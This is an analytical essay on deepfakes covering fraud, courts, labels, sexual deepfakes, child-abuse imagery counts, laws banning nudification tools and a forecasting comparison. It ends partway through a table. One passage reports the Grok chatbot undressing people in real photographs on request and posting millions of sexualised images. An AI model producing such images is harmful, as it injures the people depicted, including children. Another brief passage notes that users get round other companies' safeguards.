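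The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno provide the main experimental evidence in *The Liar's Dividend*, published in print in the *American Political Science Review* in 2025. In five survey experiments, they presented more than 15,000 American adults with real scandals and varied the politician's response. A politician who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than one who apologised or said nothing. The false claim worked when people read about the scandal but largely failed when they saw it on video, and it did not lower trust in the media.

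That result counts against Rini's fear that video would soon lose its authority, at least at the time of the experiments. The data predate current generators, which are good enough to make the excuse far more believable. Researchers would need to repeat the video part every year or two to see whether video is losing its authority.

Other work has found more general distrust. PA Consulting's *Deepfakes: a human challenge*, written for a Home Office competition in 2024, cites a study by Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou in which people who learned that a deepfake had fooled them afterwards had less trust in audio and video, and in their own judgement. *Deepfake Defences*, by the British regulator Ofcom, reported that 43% of people aged 16 and over believed they had encountered a deepfake in the previous six months. If discovering a single deception lowers trust, many people may have been affected.

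Hills reports in *How AI Deepfakes Are Breaking Our Ability to Trust What We See* that Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found people as likely to call something real fake as to call something fake real. Hills infers that people can no longer tell the difference, but the two error rates could be equal at 10%, which would make people good judges, or at 50%, which would mean they were guessing. The finding does suggest that people have become as suspicious as they are credulous. An earlier experiment by Nightingale and Farid, described by Wu and colleagues, is stronger evidence of guessing. Its participants did little better than chance at distinguishing synthetic faces from photographs and rated the synthetic ones as more trustworthy.

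These studies test people on pictures with no context. A viewer at home usually knows who posted a video, and Habgood-Coote and others think this information maintains trust.

### Courts and compulsory labels

American judges have dealt with deepfakes mainly through powers they already had. In September 2025 a California judge found in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* that a video of a supposed witness was a deepfake, and she dismissed the case of the plaintiffs who had submitted it.

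The federal courts' advisory committee on evidence has also drafted a rule for disputed recordings. A party who called a recording an AI fake would have to offer some evidence of fakery, and the other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely than not genuine. The first requirement would stop a guilty defendant from simply saying that anything could be fake, the argument *Whole Earth Review* gave its imaginary lawyer in 1985. The committee decided to hold this draft in reserve. Instead, in August 2025 the judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for comment, which would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine-made analysis that a party openly presents as such. That rule would not cover a forged video that someone passes off as real.

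PA Consulting recommended that British police record a hash of digital evidence when they collect it. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The hash can show whether a recording was altered after the police received it, but not what happened to it earlier.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generators to mark the output in a form that machines can detect, and requires people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marks, and the argument that followed was about the length of the delay, not the duty itself.

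Wu and colleagues describe the limits of the available marks. One type is a signed record attached to the file that lists how it was made and edited, but taking a screenshot or converting the file can remove it. Another type is a signal hidden in the pixels, which only a compatible detector can find. Models that people download and run at home are also outside the control of any company's website. Most importantly, a valid mark shows where a file came from but not whether the event in it took place, so a genuine photograph with a false caption would pass. Ovadya foresaw part of this in 2018, when he wrote that labelling something as forged would probably not be enough to change what people believe.

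### Fraud

A cloned-voice call like the one Ovadya forecast had happened by 2019, when a criminal imitated an executive of a British company's parent firm and persuaded the British company's chief executive to transfer about $243,000. In early 2024, a fake video conference cost Arup roughly a hundred times as much.

Scammers don't need a mass audience, so the limits that seem to have protected elections don't apply to them, and their victims may have only seconds to decide. For this reason, Kapoor and Narayanan left four scams out of their account of political deception, and they accepted that better fakes could make scams more convincing.

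Cost matters far more here, too. DeepMedia said in 2023 that cloning a voice had cost $10,000 until late the previous year and had since fallen to a few dollars. To use invented figures, suppose a scam in a relative's voice succeeds once in 200 attempts and brings in $3,000 each time:

expected income per attempt = $3,000 / 200 = $15

The scam would lose money if each cloned voice cost $10,000. If the price fell to $5, it would earn $10 a call, even if nothing about the victims changed.

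Official statistics do not show how large this business is. The US Federal Trade Commission recorded $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostors in 2024, but that figure does not separate cloned voices from strangers reading a script. Victims often cannot tell which they heard, and many never report the crime. The City of London Police, who lead on fraud in Britain, said in the UK government's February 2026 announcement that criminals were using AI to deceive victims and to increase the harm they do at unprecedented speed, but the announcement gives no figure for losses. Even a rise in impersonation fraud would not show how much AI added, because some criminals who now use cloned voices would otherwise have used their own.

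There is good evidence that fraud using synthetic media occurs, but the evidence of its scale is poor. Unlike the threat to elections, this fraud has identifiable victims and a known mechanism, and companies can respond by confirming payments through a separate channel.

### Whether the worst is only arriving late

Some specialists think the forecasts were right about the harm but wrong about when it would come. Farid, among others, describes the present loss of trust as a serious break with the past. Lyu wrote in Fortune that fakes on low-quality video calls and social media could now reliably fool ordinary viewers, and he expected 2026 to bring synthetic performers who react to people in real time. *The Deepfakes We Warned About Are Here* (August 2026), a post on the sceptics' blog The NESS, says that the blog's 2019 warnings were coming true, but admits that the blog had not foreseen what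 generative AI would do.

They have a reasonable case. The tools available in the 2020 and 2024 elections were much worse than today's, and Westling's early reassurance depended on visible flaws that have since disappeared. Image generators can now keep the same faces and places consistent across many pictures, so one forger can make several pictures of a false event that seem to come from different witnesses. Rini feared this in 2020, and her forecast of a loss of trust has until 2030 to come true.

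Nobody can refute the claim that a predicted harm is merely late unless the forecaster gives a new date. Kapoor and Narayanan list the same alarm in 2019, 2023 and 2024, each time about a new tool. A forecaster who moves the deadline after each election without the predicted harm should also lower the probability.

How much to lower a forecast depends on what was holding the harm back. Poor quality and high cost held back voice fraud, which grew once they were gone. If voters' loyalties and the difficulty of reaching voters are what limit political deception, better pictures will not remove those limits, and the harm is not merely delayed. Trust in recordings depends partly on how good fakes are and partly on whether people still know which sources to believe. Repeating the experiments on video denials with current tools would show which matters more.

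## Sexual deepfakes: growth, victims and the response of the law

People were already making sexual deepfakes when Ovadya and Foer wrote about fake wars and the loss of a shared reality, so the uncertainty was about how common they would become. Researchers who expected such pictures to stay in obscure parts of the internet greatly underestimated how many there would be.

### From face-swaps to Grok

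The face-swapping programs of 2017 needed many pictures of the target, so most early victims were famous. In 2019 DeepNude needed only one picture, and nudification tools have since become an ordinary web business. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes a typical offer in which the first few pictures are free, the customer supplies only an email address, and an everyday portrait is enough. Even children can use the tools. In 2023 faked nudes of girls caused an outcry in Spain.

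The largest recorded burst came from a much bigger company, xAI. In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress the people in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more, made over nine days according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

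The higher estimate of 3 million sexualised images in 11 days comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit. Its researchers randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, they classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised, and applied that share to all 4.6 million (The Star, *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days*, 2026).

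A sample of that size gives the share a margin of error of about 0.7 of a percentage point, or only about 30,000 images. The classification affects the total much more. "Sexualised" is a wider category than naked, and the count includes men, and perhaps invented people and users who edited pictures of themselves. The number of sexual deepfakes in the strict sense must be lower, but nobody has published it. The researchers also estimated that 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. Only about 100 pictures in the sample were in that group, so the margin of error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000.

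Even a tenth of the 3 million would be more than 27,000 pictures a day. The surge helps with a question that the history of the Kodak left open, whether a few people have a strong wish to make such pictures or many people have a weak one. Men's attitudes to women presumably did not change in the last week of December, but making a picture now took only one short public message. The surge therefore suggests that many people who would not spend an hour on a fake nude will spend a minute on one. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers counted pictures rather than users, and a small group may have made most of them.

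X said on 9 January that it had restricted image editing to paying users, but The Star reported that other users could still use it to undress people in images. xAI now says that its image generator has "rigorous protections" against sexualised images of real people. It has also begun suing users it accuses of bypassing them, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

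### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The longest-running counts concern children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, began tracking AI-made material in 2023. In 2025 its analysts identified 8,029 AI-made images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before, according to its announcement *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).

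Within that total, videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports this as a 26,385% increase, which is correct but so large partly because the starting count was only 13. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a two-year total of 15,036, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. Still images then fell by about a third, to 4,586. The foundation's analysts think some makers switched to video when freely downloadable video models appeared in 2025. They add that the totals depend partly on where they look.

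AI-made material is still a small part of what they find. The table combines the report count from the foundation's *Types of Reports* with the totals from its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* and *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*.

| Counted in 2025 | AI-made | All confirmed | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 491 | 311,610 | 0.16% |
| Images | 4,586 | 449,298 | 1.0% |
| Videos | 3,443 | 63,682 | 5.4% |

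(An earlier count of 312,030 confirmed reports gives the same 0.16%.) The shares differ because a report is one web address or one request from a child, and an address can hold one picture or thousands. The 491 reports held about 16 AI-made items each. People can play the problem down by quoting the top row or play it up by quoting the growth in videos.

Reports containing AI-made material grew fast but remained a small share of all confirmed reports. They rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, while all confirmed reports rose by 7%, so their share went from about 0.07% to 0.16%. If both growth rates held, the share would reach 10% in about five years, but two years of data are a poor basis for assuming that they will.

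*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that analysts found 6,310 AI-made images in the first six months of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025. (The annual report's figure for 2025 is slightly higher, at 4,586.) At that pace the year would end with about 12,600, well above the 2024 level, so the fall in still images did not last. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex, which matches the persistent-harm account's prediction about who the victims will be.

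Children also report fakes of themselves through Report Remove, which the foundation runs with the counselling service Childline to help under-18s in Britain get sexual images of themselves taken down. The foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* (2026) counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts judged the imagery illegal in 268 of the 420. Children have been able to flag a picture as fake only since 2025, so some of the increase may come from more of them using the option.

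These numbers exclude adults. They also exclude pictures that stay on a phone or in a private chat, because analysts never see them, and a pupil whose school deals with the matter may never contact a helpline. Analysts may also count the most convincing fakes as real photographs, since they often recognise a picture as synthetic only because they know the victim's earlier images. On the other hand, one person can generate hundreds of pictures of the same child, so 8,029 items do not mean 8,029 children. Hotline reports can only set a minimum for the number of pupils targeted, so researchers have to ask a random sample of pupils to estimate the total.

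### Why disbelief does not undo the injury

A faked video of a mayor taking a bribe harms the mayor only if people believe it, so a warning label or a sceptical public can prevent most of the damage. A fake nude harms the victim even if nobody thinks the body is hers, because someone she knows has seen her face on a naked body and she knows that he has seen it.

Grok's pictures come close to a test of this. The chatbot posted them under its own name in reply to public requests, so few viewers can have mistaken them for photographs. Köver thinks they still drew more public attention than anything the small nudification sites had done. The EU's requirement to mark AI-made output in machine-readable form began to apply to older generators on 2 December 2026, but Grok's viewers would have learned nothing new from a mark.

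Victims' own accounts are better evidence of injury than public attention. An official of the child protection charity NSPCC, quoted by the Internet Watch Foundation, said that children who contact Childline about such images are often frightened and ashamed. They feel this way even though they know the pictures are fake. In *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026), an article from the activist outlet YAC News, adult victims in the United States describe fear, lost work and months of trying to get images removed. McGlynn and her colleagues noted that many victims liken such abuse to physical assault.

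All of these people had sought help, campaigned or spoken to researchers, so their accounts show how bad the injury can be but not how often it is that bad. Some of the distress also depends on whether others might be fooled, since a girl may fear that her classmates will think the picture is real. Researchers could estimate how much by comparing victims whose pictures everyone knew to be fake with victims whose pictures fooled people.

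If people generally stopped believing that nude pictures were real, victims would get some relief. An employer who found one of a job applicant might assume it was fake, and a woman whose former partner leaked a real one could say that it was fake. This would protect her reputation, but the pictures do other harm too. A man who sends a colleague a fake nude of herself is harassing her, even if they both know it is fake.

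Doubt about whether recordings are real also helps abusers. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a "deepfake defence", in which people accused of abusing a child claim that a genuine recording is AI-made. British law treats realistic synthetic images of child abuse as photographs, so the claim does not excuse possessing the image, but it may weaken a prosecution for the abuse itself.

The Supreme Court's argument in *Ferber* still partly applies to synthetic pictures of real children, because each new copy can further harm the child shown even if nobody abused her to make the picture.

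### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act of 2025, which also sets rules for platforms, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. This includes AI-made fakes. The maximum sentence is two years when the victim is an adult, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly (Bailie, 2026).

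Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that carry users' posts have also had to remove such an image, and any duplicates, within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty and can seek $53,088 per violation.

That month the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that sell nudification tools. The letters show that the Act does little about the tools themselves. The agency told the companies that they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal, though its template letter said this was not a formal finding. A company could apparently meet that complaint by adding a request form and go on selling fake nudes, and the form would be of little use to a woman who does not know that the picture exists.

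In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs victims to a complaints website if a platform misses the 48-hour removal deadline. The notice does not name any platform that the FTC has penalised.

The deadline puts lawful speech at risk. A platform risks a large penalty for leaving up a picture it should have removed, but none under the Act for deleting one it could have kept, so a cautious company will delete in doubtful cases. Supporters can answer that a wrongly deleted picture can be restored, whereas a fake nude that stays up for a month will have been copied many times. That is a good reply when the picture shows a private person, but a weaker one for a sexual caricature of a politician, which may be political satire and lose its point within days.

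Removal also works better against leaked photographs than against fakes. According to the National Law Review, the FTC recommends that platforms hash removed pictures so they can recognise them if somebody posts them again. But anyone who has the victim's portrait can generate a new picture in about a minute, and its hash will not match.

### Who commits a crime by making one

Ballotpedia's *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) reports that by August 2026 every American state except Ohio and New Mexico had a law on sexual deepfakes. Countries and states differ most over whether it is a crime to make such a picture without sharing it.

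It is now a crime in England and Wales to intentionally create an intimate image of another adult, or ask for one, without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. Bailie places this among a newer group of offences that depend on consent rather than motive, which answers McGlynn and colleagues' 2017 criticism of English law. Only magistrates can try the offence, so it ranks among the less serious crimes.

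South Korea goes much further, allowing up to seven years in prison for making a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing, buying or watching one. Australia's federal law punishes sending such an image and allows a heavier sentence if the sender also made it. An EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing the images by June 2027 but lets them decide whether to criminalise making them. Northern Ireland's justice minister plans to criminalise both.

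Criminal laws of this kind work best when the victim can identify the offender, who is sometimes someone she knows well. *Woman victim of deepfake porn by family member helps change law* (Talker News, 2026) describes a case in which a court sentenced the victim's brother-in-law to two years and two months. Pupils who make fakes of classmates may be just as easy to find, although few people would want to send them to prison. These laws still do not reach anonymous strangers. The DEFIANCE Act would let American victims sue for compensation under federal law. The Senate has passed it, but YAC News reported in late November that House leaders had not scheduled a vote.

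### Banning the tools

Minnesota and the EU have placed legal duties on the companies that supply the tools for making sexual deepfakes. These companies are usually easier to trace than anonymous users and have more money to lose.

Minnesota's legislature passed its AI nudification ban in May 2026 by a combined vote of 197 to 1 across both chambers. The law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate part not visible in the original photograph. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

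xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. Its complaint, quoted in FOX 9's *Minnesota sued over nudification law by Elon Musk-led AI company*, calls the statute an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". Both adjectives have a legal meaning. American courts presume that a law is unconstitutional if it restricts expression because of its content, and a state must then show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling purpose. An overbroad law is one that also catches a substantial amount of protected speech.

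Mike Masnick, who edits Techdirt, made the strongest case against Minnesota's statute, although he thinks nudification apps are harmful and accepts that the state may have a legitimate interest in stopping them. The statute takes its definition of intimate parts from the state's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh, and it applies even if the person pictured agreed. On that reading, a program that shortened a woman's shorts in her own holiday photograph, at her own request, could be illegal. In July he had argued that people who use these apps deserve to be shunned, that such norms take time to form, and that a badly drafted law does not help.

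xAI argued that the ban was too broad, giving the example of a kindergarten teacher using its generator to make a dinosaur colouring page. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied with some sarcasm that the ban does not apply to dinosaurs. This answers xAI's example but not Masnick's. The reply to his point about norms is better, because press photographers had editors to enforce their norms and anonymous users of these apps do not.

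On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. He wrote that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images, and held that a company that feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while xAI appeals, in a one-sentence order without explanation. Neither ruling settles whether the ban is constitutional.

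The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026 as an amendment to the AI Act. It covers AI systems that produce realistic images or recordings of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that can produce child sexual abuse material. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026).

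The EU text addresses objections to Minnesota's by making consent the test and by exempting generators whose technical safeguards adequately prevent such pictures. Neither provision is simple to apply. A program cannot tell whether the woman in an uploaded photograph has agreed, so companies will probably refuse every such request, including lawful ones. OpenAI and Google have safeguards that block requests for nudes of real people, but Köver notes that users can get round them.

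Models that people download and run at home are the hardest to regulate. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making their developers liable for every misuse would stifle open research and leave the market to a few large companies. Under the new rules, as Köver explains them, someone who modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result. That is fair to the original developer, but the authorities must then find the individuals responsible. National regulators enforce the rules. Germany's, the Bundesnetzagentur, has received more than 40 new posts for its work under the whole AI Act.

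Britain has made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison, according to bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The government has also moved to ban nudification tools. It plans to let designated bodies test models for this risk, but companies have no legal duty to test them before release.

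### Whether removal and bans reduce the harm

There is almost no direct evidence yet of how well these laws work. Minnesota's ban applied for nine weeks, the EU's is days old, and the American removal duty has been in force for about six months. Even if platforms published how many pictures they removed, the count would not show how many new ones took their place.

The Grok episode is the best indirect evidence that taking away convenient features should prevent many of these pictures, since one such feature on one platform produced them on that scale within days. Some determined users will certainly move to sites in other countries or run a model at home, which is the usual objection. In the invented population used earlier, a ban that raised the time needed to make a picture from a minute back to an hour would stop 19,500 of 20,000 makers if many people have a weak wish to make one, but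 only 100 of 600 if few do.

Researchers could now test which case is nearer the truth by comparing complaints in Minnesota, where the law was in force from 1 August to 2 October, with those in neighbouring states before, during and after that period. The EU's ban allows the same test on a larger scale, using visits to nudification sites from inside and outside the EU. However, users can disguise their location, and those who do are likely to be the ones a ban deters least.

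## Which account forecasts better: a scoring of past and present cases

Nobody can yet say how well the new bans work, but the older cases contain enough evidence to compare how well the panic and persistent-harm accounts forecast harms. This comparison uses warnings about cameras, faked photographs and erotica as a reference class for warnings about synthetic media, so it is useful only to the extent that the older warnings resemble the new ones.

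### The outside view

The method comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued in 1979 that planners make mistakes by studying their own plan and ignoring how similar plans turned out. Kahneman gave the example of a team he had joined to write a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to need between 18 and 30 months. When one of them asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done, the expert said that about 40% had given up and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years to finish.

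*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the story and applies the method to large projects. The forecaster looks at the spread of results from similar past projects, rather than a single base rate, and places the new project within that spread. Flyvbjerg worked on roads and railways, where he had plenty of cases and could check the results (rail projects had cost on average 45% more than forecast). He concedes that a suitable class of past cases is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that the method may miss an outcome more extreme than anything in the past.

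Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles on the method and found mostly good results, with some failures. In one of the studies, the method beat its rivals only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. But each additional similarity a forecaster requires leaves fewer cases to count. This is a bigger problem for warnings about pictures than for railways, because there are about ten usable warnings, compared with hundreds of railways. People can also disagree about whether a harm persisted, whereas a railway's final cost is recorded.

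Most people who argue from history pick one favourite comparison, such as Photoshop or the Kodak, instead of using a reference class. *The outside view*, a post on Jason Collins's blog, cites a study of private equity investors in which the outside view did better than a few analogies the investor already knew. Using analogies systematically does help. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts relying on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. When experts supplied similar past cases and an administrator derived the forecast from them, 46% of forecasts were right. Even when the experts could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one, the figure was only 60%.

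Analogies may be more useful for suggesting remedies than for estimating probabilities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and concluded that such comparisons can inform policy even when the technologies differ greatly.

### Four objections

People who collect old panics tend to keep the ones that look foolish. The Pessimists Archive website describes the project as an archive of technophobia and moral panics whose backers support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". Feifer (2018), who made its podcast with Louis Anslow, concluded from dozens of cases that the impact of an innovation is "almost never as bad as predicted". But the two had studied innovations that people now take for granted, which excludes any abandoned as too dangerous.

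Green and Armstrong met the same problem when they applied their method to climate change. *The Global Warming Alarm* collected 71 proposed analogies, kept the 26 that met their criteria, and found that none of those alarms had been accurate. A 2013 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, examined two of the 26 that he knew well. One was the warning that radon gas in homes causes lung cancer. Green and Armstrong had coded it as wrong in direction, as if radon prevented cancer, although scientists believe that it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States.

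*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, checked such lists and reached the opposite result. It examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. About a third turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Some of the rest had never led to regulation. Only four were false alarms, including the American swine flu campaign of 1976 and the rules on saccharin. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen and Tickner's criteria label many highly uncertain risks as real.

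One list therefore contains no accurate alarms among 26, while the other contains four false alarms among 88. Both results depend heavily on how the researchers classified the uncertain cases. Identifying those cases and counting them both ways would address this problem. A biased collection can also contain good evidence against its collectors' view. For example, Pessimists Archive's newsletter includes the 1891 arrests over fake nudes and the 1905 blackmail gang, both of which support the persistent-harm account.

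Some alarms may look false only because people acted on them. New York passed its privacy statute after newspapers protested the *Roberson* decision. In July 2026, as Wu and colleagues describe, Google added an image generator to Google Earth and withdrew it within a day, after misleading reconstructions began to spread. Anyone who later counts that episode as a false alarm would be mistaking the effect of the withdrawal for proof that the tool was harmless.

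A forecaster can still use the old rates if people keep responding to new harms about as well as they did before. Of the ten harms coded below, five persisted. Law, professional rules or courtroom procedure limited three of the others. If nothing else limited those three, eight of the ten would have persisted without these remedies. The base rate is then 50% for a society that responds and up to 80% for one that doesn't, so the 50% figure is not a reason for legislators to do nothing.

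Past alarms also missed some harms, such as the abuse of people who performed in pornography. A list of old warnings can therefore show how often warnings came true, but not how much harm a technology did in total. Current warnings about generative AI probably miss some harms too. Wu and colleagues had 17 radiologists read 264 X-ray images, half of them synthetic. In one part of the experiment, only 41% of the radiologists noticed the fakes unprompted, and once they knew that some images were fake, they sorted them correctly 75% of the time. Forged scans did not feature in the best-known warnings of 2018, though there is no known case of a patient being harmed by one.

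The last objection is that generative AI reduces the cost and skill needed for abuse so much that the old rates no longer apply. This is a strong objection to forecasts of scale, because a yes-or-no record of whether an abuse persisted counts Theodore Larson's prison darkroom the same as Grok's 3 million images. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of which abuses will occur, because it applies mainly where cost was the obstacle, as it was for fraud. In a 2026 case that Wu and colleagues cite, criminals used executives' cloned voices and faked message threads to obtain €95 million in transfers from the Italian wealth manager Fideuram, several times the Arup loss. A forecaster should therefore go well above the old rate for fraud, but has much less reason to do so for political persuasion.

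### How long the law took

The old cases might also predict how long it takes to pass a law against an abuse. New York took 15 years to pass a law on the use of people's faces in advertising. Congress took seven and a half years to get from the Reddit face-swaps of November 2017 to the Take It Down Act of May 2025. By this measure, legislation now takes half as long.

How long lawmakers took to act depends on the starting date and the legislature. If sexual deepfakes are the same abuse as the faked nudes of 1888, Congress took 137 years to act. But Virginia acted less than two years after the Reddit posts.

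The delay before lawmakers act is more consistent when counted from the scandal instead of the first abuse. Abigail Roberson lost her case in 1902, and the legislature acted at its next session. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on nudification tools, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Grok's pictures flooded X a few weeks later. In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, added a ban to its negotiating position, and the Parliament included one too. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. In both cases lawmakers took about a year after the outrage, although nudification tools had existed since 2019. The EU also had a suitable bill already under discussion. Two cases are too few to establish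 a rule, but they suggest that much of the delay is the wait for a victim, or a large number of victims, whom legislators cannot ignore.

Regulators can act faster when an existing law fits. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded on 11 June 2026 that X and xAI lacked valid consent to use people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes. The companies promised quarterly reports and yearly independent audits, which may eventually give researchers better figures.

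A shorter delay does not necessarily mean fewer victims. In an invented example, an abuse with 100 victims a year for 15 years harms 1,500 people, while one that starts at 100 a year and doubles annually harms 25,500 in eight years.

### Ten old predictions

The table lists ten predicted harms from the three historical cases. A harm counts as having persisted only if evidence from before 2017 shows that it did, so that synthetic media can serve as a separate test. Lord Campbell's warning about corrupted morals is left out because it was too vague to check.

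The fourth column is for a rule that falls between the two accounts. Under this rule, the forecast is an 85% chance that the harm will persist if someone uses the picture against a particular person and gains money, votes, sexual gratification or revenge by doing so, and a 20% chance otherwise.

| Predicted harm | Alarm | Persisted? | Victim and gain? | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers photograph people in public | 1880s | No, faded | No | 20% |
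| Advertisers use faces without consent | 1888 | No, absorbed | Yes | 85% |
| Men expose women in pictures out of spite | 1889 | Yes | Yes | 85% |
| People sell or share faked nudes | 1888 | Yes | Yes | 85% |
| Blackmailers use faked nudes | 1905 | Yes | Yes | 85% |
| Faked pictures ruin reputations | 1869 | Yes | Yes | 85% |
| Swindlers use faked pictures | 1869 | Yes | Yes | 85% |
| The public stops believing photographs | 1869 | No, absorbed | No | 20% |
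| Courts stop accepting photographs | 1985 | No, absorbed | No | 20% |
| Erotica leads its readers into sex crime | 20th century | No, faded | No | 20% |

Five harms persisted and five did not. Suppose that a supporter of the panic account gives every harm a 10% chance of persisting, and a supporter of the persistent-harm account gives every harm 90%. Their Brier scores are:

Panic rule = [5 × (0.10 − 1)² + 5 × (0.10 − 0)²] / 10 = (4.05 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.41

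Persistence rule = [5 × (0.90 − 1)² + 5 × (0.90 − 0)²] / 10 = (0.05 + 4.05) / 10 = 0.41

A person who said 50% every time would score 0.25 and beat both accounts. Milder versions of the accounts would not beat 0.25 either, because the ten harms split evenly and no single probability for all of them can do better. A forecaster can do better only by giving different harms different probabilities.

If the mixed rule sorted every harm correctly, it would score:

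[5 × (0.85 − 1)² + 5 × (0.20 − 0)²] / 10 = (0.1125 + 0.20) / 10 ≈ 0.03

On the actual coding it makes one bad mistake. Advertising had identifiable victims and offenders who profited, so the rule predicts persistence, but the law kept the abuse within limits:

[5 × 0.0225 + 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.7225] / 10 = 0.995 / 10 ≈ 0.10

That single error accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. Adding a third condition, that the offender must be hard to find or punish, would remove the error, because advertisers are neither. The score would return to 0.03, but the rule would then be tailored to the one case it got wrong.

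### What changes when the disputed cases move

Several of the codings could reasonably go the other way. Misuse of faces in advertising has continued, so it could be coded as persisting. The evidence for swindles is little more than Mumler's ghosts and the fugitive with the Taft picture 43 years later. Most Kodak owners gained little from photographing strangers, but newspapers paid double for pictures of people caught unawares. The three sexual harms overlap so much that they could count as one. The list could also include body dissatisfaction caused by retouched pictures, which psychologists still record although it has no particular victim.

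| Coding | Panic rule | Persistence rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Advertising persisted | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Swindles did not persist | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Street photographers gained | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Swindles did not persist, and street photographers gained | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| The three sexual harms count as one | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
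| Retouched bodies added as persisted | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.15 |

Moving a single case reverses the ranking of the panic and persistence rules. If *p* is the share of listed harms that persisted, the panic rule scores 0.01 + 0.8*p* and the persistence rule scores 0.81 − 0.8*p*. The rule that matches more than half of the listed cases therefore wins. The comparison measures how someone drew up the list, which is the selection objection again.

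The mixed rule scores best in every row, though sometimes by a small margin. In its worst row, four of the ten harms persisted and the rule scored 0.24, the same as giving every harm a 40% chance of persisting.

A more serious reason for caution is that the rule was fitted to these cases. Its single question sorts nine of the ten harms correctly. Tossing a coin for each harm would do at least as well about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024), but someone who tried fifty unrelated questions would have about a 40% chance of finding one that did. The 85% and 20% figures also came after the outcomes were known.

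### A test on synthetic media

Forecasts made since 2017 provide a partial test. "Yes" here means that people have repeatedly recorded the harm by December 2026, a lower standard than the harm lasting for decades.

| Forecast | Happened? | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes spread from celebrities to ordinary women | Yes | 85% |
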